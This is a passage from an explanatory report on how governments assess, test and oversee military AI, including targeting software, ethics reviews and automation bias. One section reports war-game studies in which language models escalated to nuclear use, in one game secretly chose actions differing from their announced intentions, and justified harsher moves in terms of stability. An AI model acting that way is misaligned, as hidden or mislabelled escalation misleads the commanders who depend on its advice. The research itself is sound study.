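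The CSIS proposal addresses the largest gap the three examples reveal. Many of the existing checks would also suit software that ranks targets for an officer. Officials could ask whether the officer has enough information to exercise judgment, whether the ranking accounts for civilians nearby, and whether anyone monitors changes in the data. Limits on the region, the types of target and the age of the intelligence could replace limits on flight time, which would not apply.

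The difficult part would be deciding what counts as selecting a target. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". One could argue that a program does this when it puts a vehicle at the top of a strike list, or that it only makes a suggestion and the officer selects the target by approving it. An extension that used the existing definition without settling this point might change very little.

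A rule that covered every program with some role in targeting would require too many senior reviews. According to GAO, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Most may have nothing to do with choosing targets, but four senior officials could not closely examine even a modest share of them, along with every substantial update. A narrower rule might require senior review only when software nominates or ranks particular targets for lethal attack, and leave software for maps, translation and logistics to ordinary checks.

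## Ethics assessments and who signs them

The program that ranks 40 targets does not need the Pentagon's senior review, but it can still be given an ethics assessment. This is a written examination of an AI system's moral risks, in which named people agree to reduce or accept those risks. It covers questions the law leaves open, such as how many mistakes a force should tolerate from a tool it could lawfully use. Most assessments start from a short list of principles, which defence ministries have been trying to turn into procedures since 2020.

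### The American and NATO principles

The US military was the first in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Department of Defense adopted five of them on 21 February 2020 and reaffirmed them the following year:

- **Responsible:** personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
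- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology well enough, and can audit its data, methods and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

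NATO agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The list is close to the American one, but it makes lawfulness a separate principle and is more explicit that people should be able to understand the systems. NATO set up a review board in 2022 to help its members apply the principles. Each member still decides which weapons and software to use.

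The "equitable" principle matters in targeting. If a model mistakes farm vehicles for launchers more often in one valley than in another, people in the first valley are at greater risk of being bombed. The principles do not specify how large that difference may be or who decides.

### The Pentagon's toolkit

In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six "tenets" for putting its AI principles into practice. Its 2022 plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, divided the work into 64 lines of effort. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the services and defence agencies carry it out with their own staff and money.

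The main tool for project teams is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the office released in November 2023. A team can begin using it while the project is still an idea. The team works out which principles and rules apply, writes "statements of concern" about what could go wrong, and decides how to measure and reduce each problem. It updates this record as it tests and uses the system. The toolkit applies to any kind of AI, including both the ranking program and the tank hunter.

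The toolkit's weakness is that it is voluntary. The team that builds a system normally answers the questions about it, and no outsider has to read the answers. The toolkit also gives nobody new power to stop a project, so the decision to accept a risk stays with whichever manager or commander already had it.

### JSP 936 in the United Kingdom

British project teams have less choice because they must follow the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence* notes that the directive covers digital systems as well as robotic and autonomous ones. Decision-support systems are therefore included. The rules apply from a system's planning to its retirement, and teams have to assess ethical risks along the way.

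The form that teams fill in is in the directive's second part, an ethical risk assessment toolkit that remains unpublished, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a set of discussion cards made with the ministry's research laboratory. The cards give some idea of the form's questions. On one card, *The UK's AI Principles*, teams describe how a system might fail, who would suffer, how people might misuse it, and what would happen if the force did not use it. The last question is a good one because rejecting a tool can also lead to deaths.

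UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must ensure that the organisation has the processes, policies and what the UK Ministry of Defence calls "escalation methods" to show that it has dealt with each principle. The job is mainly to make the process work, including getting serious risks to someone senior enough to decide on them.

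Outsiders advise the UK Ministry of Defence through an ethics panel that includes academics, companies and civil society. The panel had met ten times when the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which credits it with an instrumental role in developing the ministry's principles. The panel is advisory and does not approve individual systems.

### Australia's method

Australia's approach is the most concrete on paper but has the least authority. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021) provides three documents. The first is a checklist on which the team describes the military setting, the kinds of decision the AI will support, and how the AI works with its human operators (iTnews, *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*). The checklist therefore covers decision-support systems. The second is a risk matrix that lists each ethical issue with the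 planned action and the person responsible.

The third, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is needed only when the risk is above a certain threshold. In it, the contractor explains how its software will meet the government's legal and ethical requirements. The plan can also supply information for Article 36 reviews, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research agency behind the method. It makes some sense for the contractor to write the plan, because it knows the software best. But the company is then describing the risks of its own product, so the department needs staff who know enough to challenge what it says.

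The method came out of a single workshop and does not represent the views of the Australian government. No official has to use it, and it gives no one the authority to refuse a system. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, tried it on a tactical command and control system that existed only as a concept. Changing a design costs least at that stage, but a trial on an unbuilt system can't show whether the method prevents errors.

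### France's standing committee

France has a permanent body for such questions, the Defence Ethics Committee, which defence minister Florence Parly set up in January 2020. Its 18 members include serving officers and civilians from fields such as law, philosophy, medicine and science. Outsiders play a larger role than in the other three countries because they sit on the committee and help write its opinions.

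The committee usually advises the minister on a whole class of technology. In a 2021 opinion, it recommended that France give up fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders kept control of them under strict conditions. The minister can reject its advice.

The committee can study a technology years before anyone orders a product, and project managers cannot rush it. It could examine decision-support systems in the same way. But the officer at headquarters could not judge from an opinion on targeting software in general whether a particular program is good enough to use in a particular valley, so someone still has to assess each system.

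### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a headquarters wants to use the ranking program in the farming valley. The assessment below is based partly on the British questions and the Australian matrix. All its details and numbers are invented.

The project team first describes the tool, which produces a daily list of 40 vehicles that may be missile launchers. Officers approve or reject each vehicle during the normal 72-hour planning cycle. The tool is not for choosing people or for dynamic targeting.

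The team then lists the people whom the program could affect. These include enemy crews, nearby villagers, the port workers whom the launchers are attacking, and the approving officers, who may take the blame for an error. The team also shows its draft to an agronomist who has worked in the valley. She points out that the harvest begins in three weeks, when farmers will drive tall machinery at night to avoid the heat. No engineer had thought of this, and the training images contain almost no harvesters.

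The team next considers foreseeable misuse. A commander in a hurry may use the list for dynamic targeting anyway. Someone may load a file of suspects' cars, which would turn a tool for finding launchers into one for finding people. Staff may start to treat 40 as a daily quota. The enemy may fix radar reflectors to farm lorries. The team also considers that if headquarters rejects the program, analysts working by hand will find only ten targets a day, so more launchers will survive to fire at the port.

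To estimate the main harm, the team runs the program on old images in which analysts already know what each vehicle was. The team finds that 5% of the vehicles on a typical list are civilian. Officers who spend ten minutes on each target catch three-quarters of these errors. The team also proposes flying a drone over every approved vehicle within 500 metres of a house. In trials, this caught four-fifths of the remaining errors.

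on each list: 40 × 0.05 = 2 civilian vehicles
after the officers' review: 2 × 1/4 = 0.5
after the drone check: 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1

Assuming for simplicity that all the errors are near houses, the remaining risk is one wrongly approved civilian vehicle every ten days, or three a month. The trials measured the drone check in clear weather. If cloud made the check useless, the figure would be 15 a month.

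Analysts who pick ten targets a day by hand get 1% wrong, which comes to 0.1 a day, the same as with the program. The program's error rate for each approved target is about a quarter of the analysts' rate, but the force would attack about four times as many targets. The villagers would therefore face the same number of mistaken strikes as before, while the people at the port would get the benefit. This trade-off may well be worth it, but the person who signs the assessment should know about it.

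The team then turns the risks into conditions, each with an owner:

| Risk | Condition | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles near houses | A drone checks each one, and nobody approves a strike if cloud prevents the check. | Head of intelligence |
| Harvesters mistaken for launchers | Engineers add images of harvesters and repeat the test before the harvest. | Supplier |
| Officers approve targets unread | Four officers share the list, with ten minutes for each target. | Chief of staff |
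| Use against people or fast-moving targets | The supplier disables both uses. Restoring either one requires a new assessment. | Programme manager |
| Old data on where families are living | The program marks any estimate based on data more than two days old. | Civil affairs officer |

Someone other than the programme manager should decide whether to accept the remaining risk, because her superiors judge her partly on whether she delivers on time. In this example, the general in charge of operations decides, and he will also answer for the strikes. He can refuse, approve, or approve for a narrower use. An engineer who thinks the drone figure is too optimistic attaches a one-page dissent. The general approves the program for six weeks, until the harvest is under way, and signs a statement that he expects about three mistaken approvals a month if all the conditions hold.

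The next review is due the day the approval expires, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the unit moves to another valley, or a strike hits a civilian vehicle.

### Whether assessments change anything

The best evidence on real projects comes from a GAO survey in the summer of 2025, which asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included tools that identify targets and tools that support tactical decisions. NPR reports that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the 2021 tenets, and six had identified risks in using their system in operations. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

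Some of those projects were at an early stage, and GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The published answers mostly concern whether teams went through the steps. Six teams found risks, but it isn't clear whether any of them redesigned a product, limited its use or abandoned it as a result. A survey would have to look for changes like those in the example above, where the agronomist's remark led to new training images and a second test.

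The wider programme has also moved slowly. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. The working council meant to help parts of the department with shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at four of the ten components said that collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had during that gap.

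British evidence is mostly about setting up the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe the senior officers as "in the foothills", still working out where to find people for the job. A year later every major organisation had appointed a senior officer, but neither the British nor the French government appears to publish how many projects an assessment has stopped or altered. In France it's also hard to separate the committee's influence from the minister's own views, since Parly had publicly rejected "killer robots" before the committee existed.

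There is decent evidence that ethics assessments get people to write risks down, but very little evidence that they save lives. This does not show that assessments are useless, because teams that drop a bad idea after one rarely publish that they did.

### Vague, self-administered and slow

Principles that use words such as "appropriate" and "reliable" let a team approve almost anything, as critics often complain. A finished assessment leaves less room for this if the team has to give numbers and names. For example, reviewers can check a prediction of "three mistaken approvals a month" at the next review, whereas "the system is reliable" is hard to disprove. However, the American toolkit doesn't require teams to be that specific, and outsiders can't judge the British form while it is secret.

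The complaint that teams assess their own work is harder to answer. Engineers have to be involved because nobody else understands the system as well, but they and the company paid to build it want the project to succeed. A reviewer from outside the project would help, as long as they can see the test data and take disagreements to someone above the project manager. The British panel and the French committee are more independent, but they are so far removed from individual projects that they are unlikely to catch a detail such as a missing photograph of a harvester.

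Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made the complaint about speed most forcefully. In a January 2026 speech he called it unacceptable that the department runs on committee cycles "measured in months and years". He has a point, because a launcher can destroy a ship while a headquarters waits for paperwork. But much of an assessment can happen while engineers are still building the tool, and a threshold like Australia's exempts low-risk software from the longer assessment. The Pentagon originally presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, reasoning that troops adopt a tool sooner if they trust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that people should treat responsible AI as the same thing as "operationally effective AI". That is a little too simple, because a program can be very effective at destroying launchers and still kill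 more villagers than a decent commander would accept.

### The January 2026 strategy

American policy changed sharply on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of its first seven projects is a network of AI agents for planning and decision support, extending to "kill chain execution".

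The strategy also redefines Responsible AI to cover models free of ideological "tuning" and of suppliers' limits on lawful military use. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said it means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". That leaves little room for ethics assessments, which mostly concern choices among lawful options. He also said the days of "equitable AI" were gone. He was attacking diversity policies, but "equitable" is the second of the department's five principles. A staff officer might reasonably wonder whether checking a targeting model for bias is still welcome.

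Two practical changes in the strategy may matter more than the definition. The first is a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". The ethical principles, the tenets and the 2022 plan are all department policy, so the board could apparently waive them. The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. If the ranking program relied on such a model, the supplier could replace it before the general in the example had finished his six weeks. Assessing every new model would be a lot of work, but without a new assessment his signature would apply to a model that nobody had assessed.

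The strategy does not withdraw the 2020 principles, but it requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new approach, so it is unclear how much the principles matter in practice. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as how the department carries out the principles. They matter most for autonomous weapons, where they are part of the senior review. The 2021 tenets also remain, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that they are only a memo and lack the force of a department instruction. The toolkit was voluntary from the start, and neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum mentions it.

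### The withdrawal of the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security had given ethics assessment more weight. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), warns that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections. A framework issued with it banned some uses, classified others as high-impact, and set minimum steps for agencies to manage their risks, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains. One ban directly affected targeting by barring agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained people oversaw it.

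Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 one "and associated guidance". EPIC objects that the new memorandum directs agencies to respect rights but gives them no comparable framework. That is true of the memorandum itself, but the White House also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. The policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require impact assessments for high-impact uses, so some of what the government withdrew could return. However, the qualifier could allow large departures from the civilian rules, and the memorandum does not require the agencies to publish the policy.

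It also keeps commanders responsible, but the passage that does so concerns free speech, surveillance and the privacy of American citizens, and does nothing for civilians abroad. The 2020 principles predate the 2024 memorandum and do not depend on it, so withdrawing the memorandum did not cancel them.

Outsiders now find it harder to learn who would sign an assessment. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Chief Digital and AI Office is now the Super Intelligence Office and that its website lists only two officials. In November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System programme.

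### The assessments Congress requires

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 is the part of the American system that a policy board can't waive. Section 1533 requires a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer to create a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and "compliance with ethical principles", with closer assessment for riskier uses. It must also include a process for approving each model's uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied to keep the section in the act, says the section gives oversight a lasting basis.

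The section can fairly be called "durable" because changing it would take another act of Congress. It is also slow, with the framework due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems by January 2028. The act does not set a passing score or specify what "governance structures" should look like, so the department will largely decide how strict to be.

Congress defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year inside the department, and excluded systems that are still only in research or testing. The Maven Smart System, with its 20,000 users, qualifies. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users, and that the act leaves unclear how the department must assess them. A popular tool for drafting emails would have to meet the deadline for major systems, but a targeting program with 300 users might not.

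## Test evidence before fielding

The general who approved the ranking program relied on two test results. Officers had caught three-quarters of the program's errors, and a drone check had caught four-fifths of the rest. Legal reviewers and senior officials also rely on results like these, and their decisions can't be much better than the tests.

A useful test has to resemble the conditions in which troops will use the system. Testers need to try the tank hunter in smoke, in rain and on roads full of farm traffic, as well as on the clear range where engineers collected their images. They also need an opposing team with the time and money to fool the munition using nets, decoys and tyres. After each update, testers have to repeat enough of this work to notice if the new version has become worse at something the old one did well. Soldiers with ordinary training should operate the system during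 tests, because the supplier's engineers already know how to avoid its faults.

### The test rules in Directive 3000.09

Section 3 of the directive contains the Department of Defense's rules for testing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The rules apply regardless of how the department buys a weapon or whether the weapon needs senior review.

Each weapon must go through developmental testing, while engineers can still change the design, and operational testing, in which troops use it in realistic conditions. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and repeatedly check the weapon's resistance to cyberattack. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

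The directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" as a cause of failure, along with decoys and coding errors. If an operator misreads the screen and the weapon hits the wrong vehicle, the system has failed, even if the recognition model labelled everything correctly.

Testing continues after the first operational test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, can direct further data collection. Later changes to the weapon need enough testing to show that they have not degraded "critical safety features". The amount of testing depends partly on how a change affects the weapon's operating states. The tank hunter might have four states: flying to the area, searching, diving and breaking off. If engineers add a fifth, such as waiting on the ground, the new state needs its own tests. If they change which state can follow which, the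 whole weapon may need another operational test.

This scheme suits conventional software better than trained models. The retrained tank hunter, for instance, kept the same four states but wrongly matched eight times as many civilian vehicles. The directive requires testing after such an update, but the tests may not reveal the problem unless someone has decided that the rate of false matches is a critical safety feature.

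The service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests, such as a move from the desert to a farming valley. Either kind of change may also require a new legal review. The goal is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended attacks. A simple calculation shows how much testing even a modest target would require.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

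Suppose testers send the tank hunter past civilian vehicles 300 times and it never attacks one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on *p* by asking which failure rate would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*
for *n* = 300: *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Three hundred trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate near 1%. Testers would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

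The retrained tank hunter made 8 false matches per 1,000 civilian vehicles. If the engineers had tested it on only 100, they would have had a 45% chance of seeing no false matches.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that they resemble the conditions of use. Testers can violate the first assumption without noticing. If they make 300 passes over the same ten lorries, they have something closer to ten trials, and ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

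Combat violates the assumptions more thoroughly because the enemy looks for the weapon's weaknesses. Munitions also tend to fail together, because every one in the unit has the same model. A camouflage net that hides a target from one will probably hide it from the other fifty, whereas fifty gunners would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's quality is usually given as two rates. Sensitivity is the share of hostile vehicles it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless vehicles it correctly ignores. Suppose both are 95%, and that 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile. Out of 10,000 vehicles:

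hostile vehicles flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
harmless vehicles flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
share of alarms that are right: 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

Five out of six alarms are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 95% of launchers and 95% of lorries. A supplier that tested it on equal numbers of each could truthfully report that 95% of its alarms were correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct alarms to only 17%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would bring it to 91%. Reviewers should therefore ask about false alarms first.

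This calculation assumes that the share of hostile vehicles is known and that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the field. Neither assumption is safe in war. If most of the launchers leave the valley and 1 vehicle in 1,000 is hostile, only 2% of alarms are correct, even though the software hasn't changed. Camouflage lowers sensitivity, and decoys lower specificity.

A second detector of the same quality would raise the share of correct alarms to about 78% if analysts acted only when both agreed. This figure holds only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. A camera image might well show that the "launcher" on the radar is a farm lorry with a reflector attached. A second photograph run through the same model would add much less.

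### Testing the officer and the software together

The ethics assessment multiplied the program's error rate by the share of errors that officers miss. That is reasonable if testers measured both in the same trial, but it can mislead if they tested the program in a laboratory and the officers elsewhere, because people work differently with different software.

Two hypothetical programs are each tested on a list of 200 vehicles. The first wrongly lists ten civilian vehicles as targets, but officers have learned to distrust it and catch eight of them. The second wrongly lists only five, but officers relax because it is usually right, and they catch two. The more accurate program therefore leaves three civilian vehicles on the approved list, one more than the less accurate program. Automation bias may explain this, or the second program's remaining mistakes may be the hard cases, such as harvesters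 at night, which people also mistake for launchers.

A test of the pair therefore needs officers who work through cases with known answers, some with the program and some without, preferably assigned by lot. Several measures are useful:

- Wrong approvals and wrong rejections by officers with the program, by officers alone and by the program alone.
- The share of the program's errors that officers catch, and the share of its correct recommendations that they reject.
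- How both shares change when the time for each target falls from ten minutes to one.
- How long officers take to notice that the program has started to fail, and whether they stop using it.

Overall accuracy is less useful, because a program can score well on many easy cases and still make a few disastrous errors. Testers also have to be careful about how many errors they plant. If one case in five is wrong, officers will soon become more suspicious than they would be if the program were wrong once in a hundred cases.

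### Language models in simulated crises

These measures need a correct answer to compare with, and advice on strategy rarely has one. Experts disagree about whether to blockade a port, even after seeing the results. Researchers have instead put language models into simulated crises and recorded their choices.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulations where one model played all eight invented countries. The simulations started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly. Arms races developed, and in rare cases a country used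 nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts this design to study other risks, including legal ones.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their results cannot show whether people would have been calmer. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a two-move game about a crisis near Taiwan with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Three OpenAI models then simulated whole teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to the humans. The simulated discussions were also oddly harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, a serious defect in a tool meant to predict how particular people will act.

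Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with groups of students at American universities in four simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. But the students were not experts, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. More worryingly, the models chose more severe actions as the crises went on but still justified them mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so an officer who read only the reasons might miss the change.

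The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

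GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Testers who had tried only the open-ended version would have thought the model cautious. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the scenarios may explain some of the difference.

The game's rules also explain part of the violence. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A concession usually loses territory, which helps explain why no model made one, a result Payne finds puzzling. The rules also include accidents that escalate a nuclear action beyond what the player intended. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

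In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording. They put each version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

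The two results are closer than they look, because Payne counts games while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one. That is about half of Payne's 95%, so the rules, the scenarios or the choice of models must account for the rest.

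For a staff officer, the more practical finding from Jensen and colleagues is that the models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Someone who asks only once gets one confident answer and can't see this variation. Consistency doesn't imply restraint either, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

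Simulations like these can show that a model can make a dangerous recommendation, and that a deadline or a different country's name can change its advice. They can also help a buyer compare models. They cannot show how often a model would recommend escalation in a real headquarters, where it would have other instructions and documents, and where staff could ask for options outside a fixed menu. None of these studies measured what commanders did after reading a model's advice, which a test of commander and model together would have to measure. Jensen and colleagues also limit their findings to the exact versions they tested, so such results would soon be out of date under the January strategy's 30-day goal for adopting new models.

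### US capacity to run the tests

CBS News reports that Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to get an independent view of how weapons perform in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions not required by law and to cut its staff. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group went from 19 posts to 5.

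The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO says several factors contributed to the drop. Remaining staff told the auditors they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

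The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, and GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. But the office lost staff just as the department began pushing to field weapons faster. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Some of its staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing. Directive 3000.09 requires this testing on every route, but if the office does not oversee a programme, the service that wants the weapon may be the only one checking the results.

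Outsiders can check less test evidence than before. The Pentagon's weapons testing office removed all its public reports from its website, and in August 2026 two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 could partly fix this. It gave the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency, until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. These methods could cover the ranking program, which the directive mostly leaves out. The memorandum requires them to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. In its letter, Senator Gallego's office worried that the revised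 directive might instead compress testing, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the resulting risks.

The same memorandum mentions an AI test range, where forces could try systems against realistic deception before using them in war. It calls for an advanced computing plan that "should include" a range, if Congress provides the money, but it does not order anyone to build one. Neither the passage on test methods nor the one on the range gives the operational test office a role.

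## How people respond to machine advice

In the last section's invented test, officers caught eight of ten errors from a program they distrusted but only two of five from a better one. Experiments and real accidents show that people can err by following advice they should doubt or by rejecting advice that is right.

Following a machine's bad advice is called automation bias, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, an officer approves a harvester as a target because the program lists it as a launcher. In an error of omission, the officer misses a launcher in plain view because the program gave no alert. The opposite is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot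 down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The usual example of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a US Army crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles with a Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a coded "friend or foe" query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence, as their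 rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons. In this case the computer based its conclusion on the aircraft's flight path and the missing reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

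The crew had also learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied.

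In the same campaign another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war therefore hit friendly aircraft (Hawley 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, found that earlier tests had exposed the classification problem. Developers never fully fixed it, and the crews' training didn't include a warning about it. He blames automation bias, but holds mainly designers, trainers and commanders responsible for it. Over 25 years they had turned operators into supervisors of an automatic system, while still training them largely through rote drills.

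The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had misread one flight in 10,000, crews would have seen about four false missiles as well as the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, so teaching crews to hesitate would also have risked letting real missiles through.

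The Tornado case fits the definition of automation bias only partly, because the crew had little evidence against the symbol on the screen. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes, and the Tornado's own transponder probably had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The soldiers should have waited, since the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had learned not to wait. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's procedures require people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's, and a more sceptical operator would have to break the rules to correct it.

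### Why people over-rely on machines or reject them

Heavy workload is one proposed cause of automation bias. An officer with 40 targets, two radios and a briefing to prepare has little attention left for checking a recommendation, and so uses it as a shortcut instead of looking for other evidence. Time pressure has a similar effect, because the officer may have to decide before contrary evidence arrives.

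A machine's good record can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found them all correct has good reason to think that checking is usually a waste of time.

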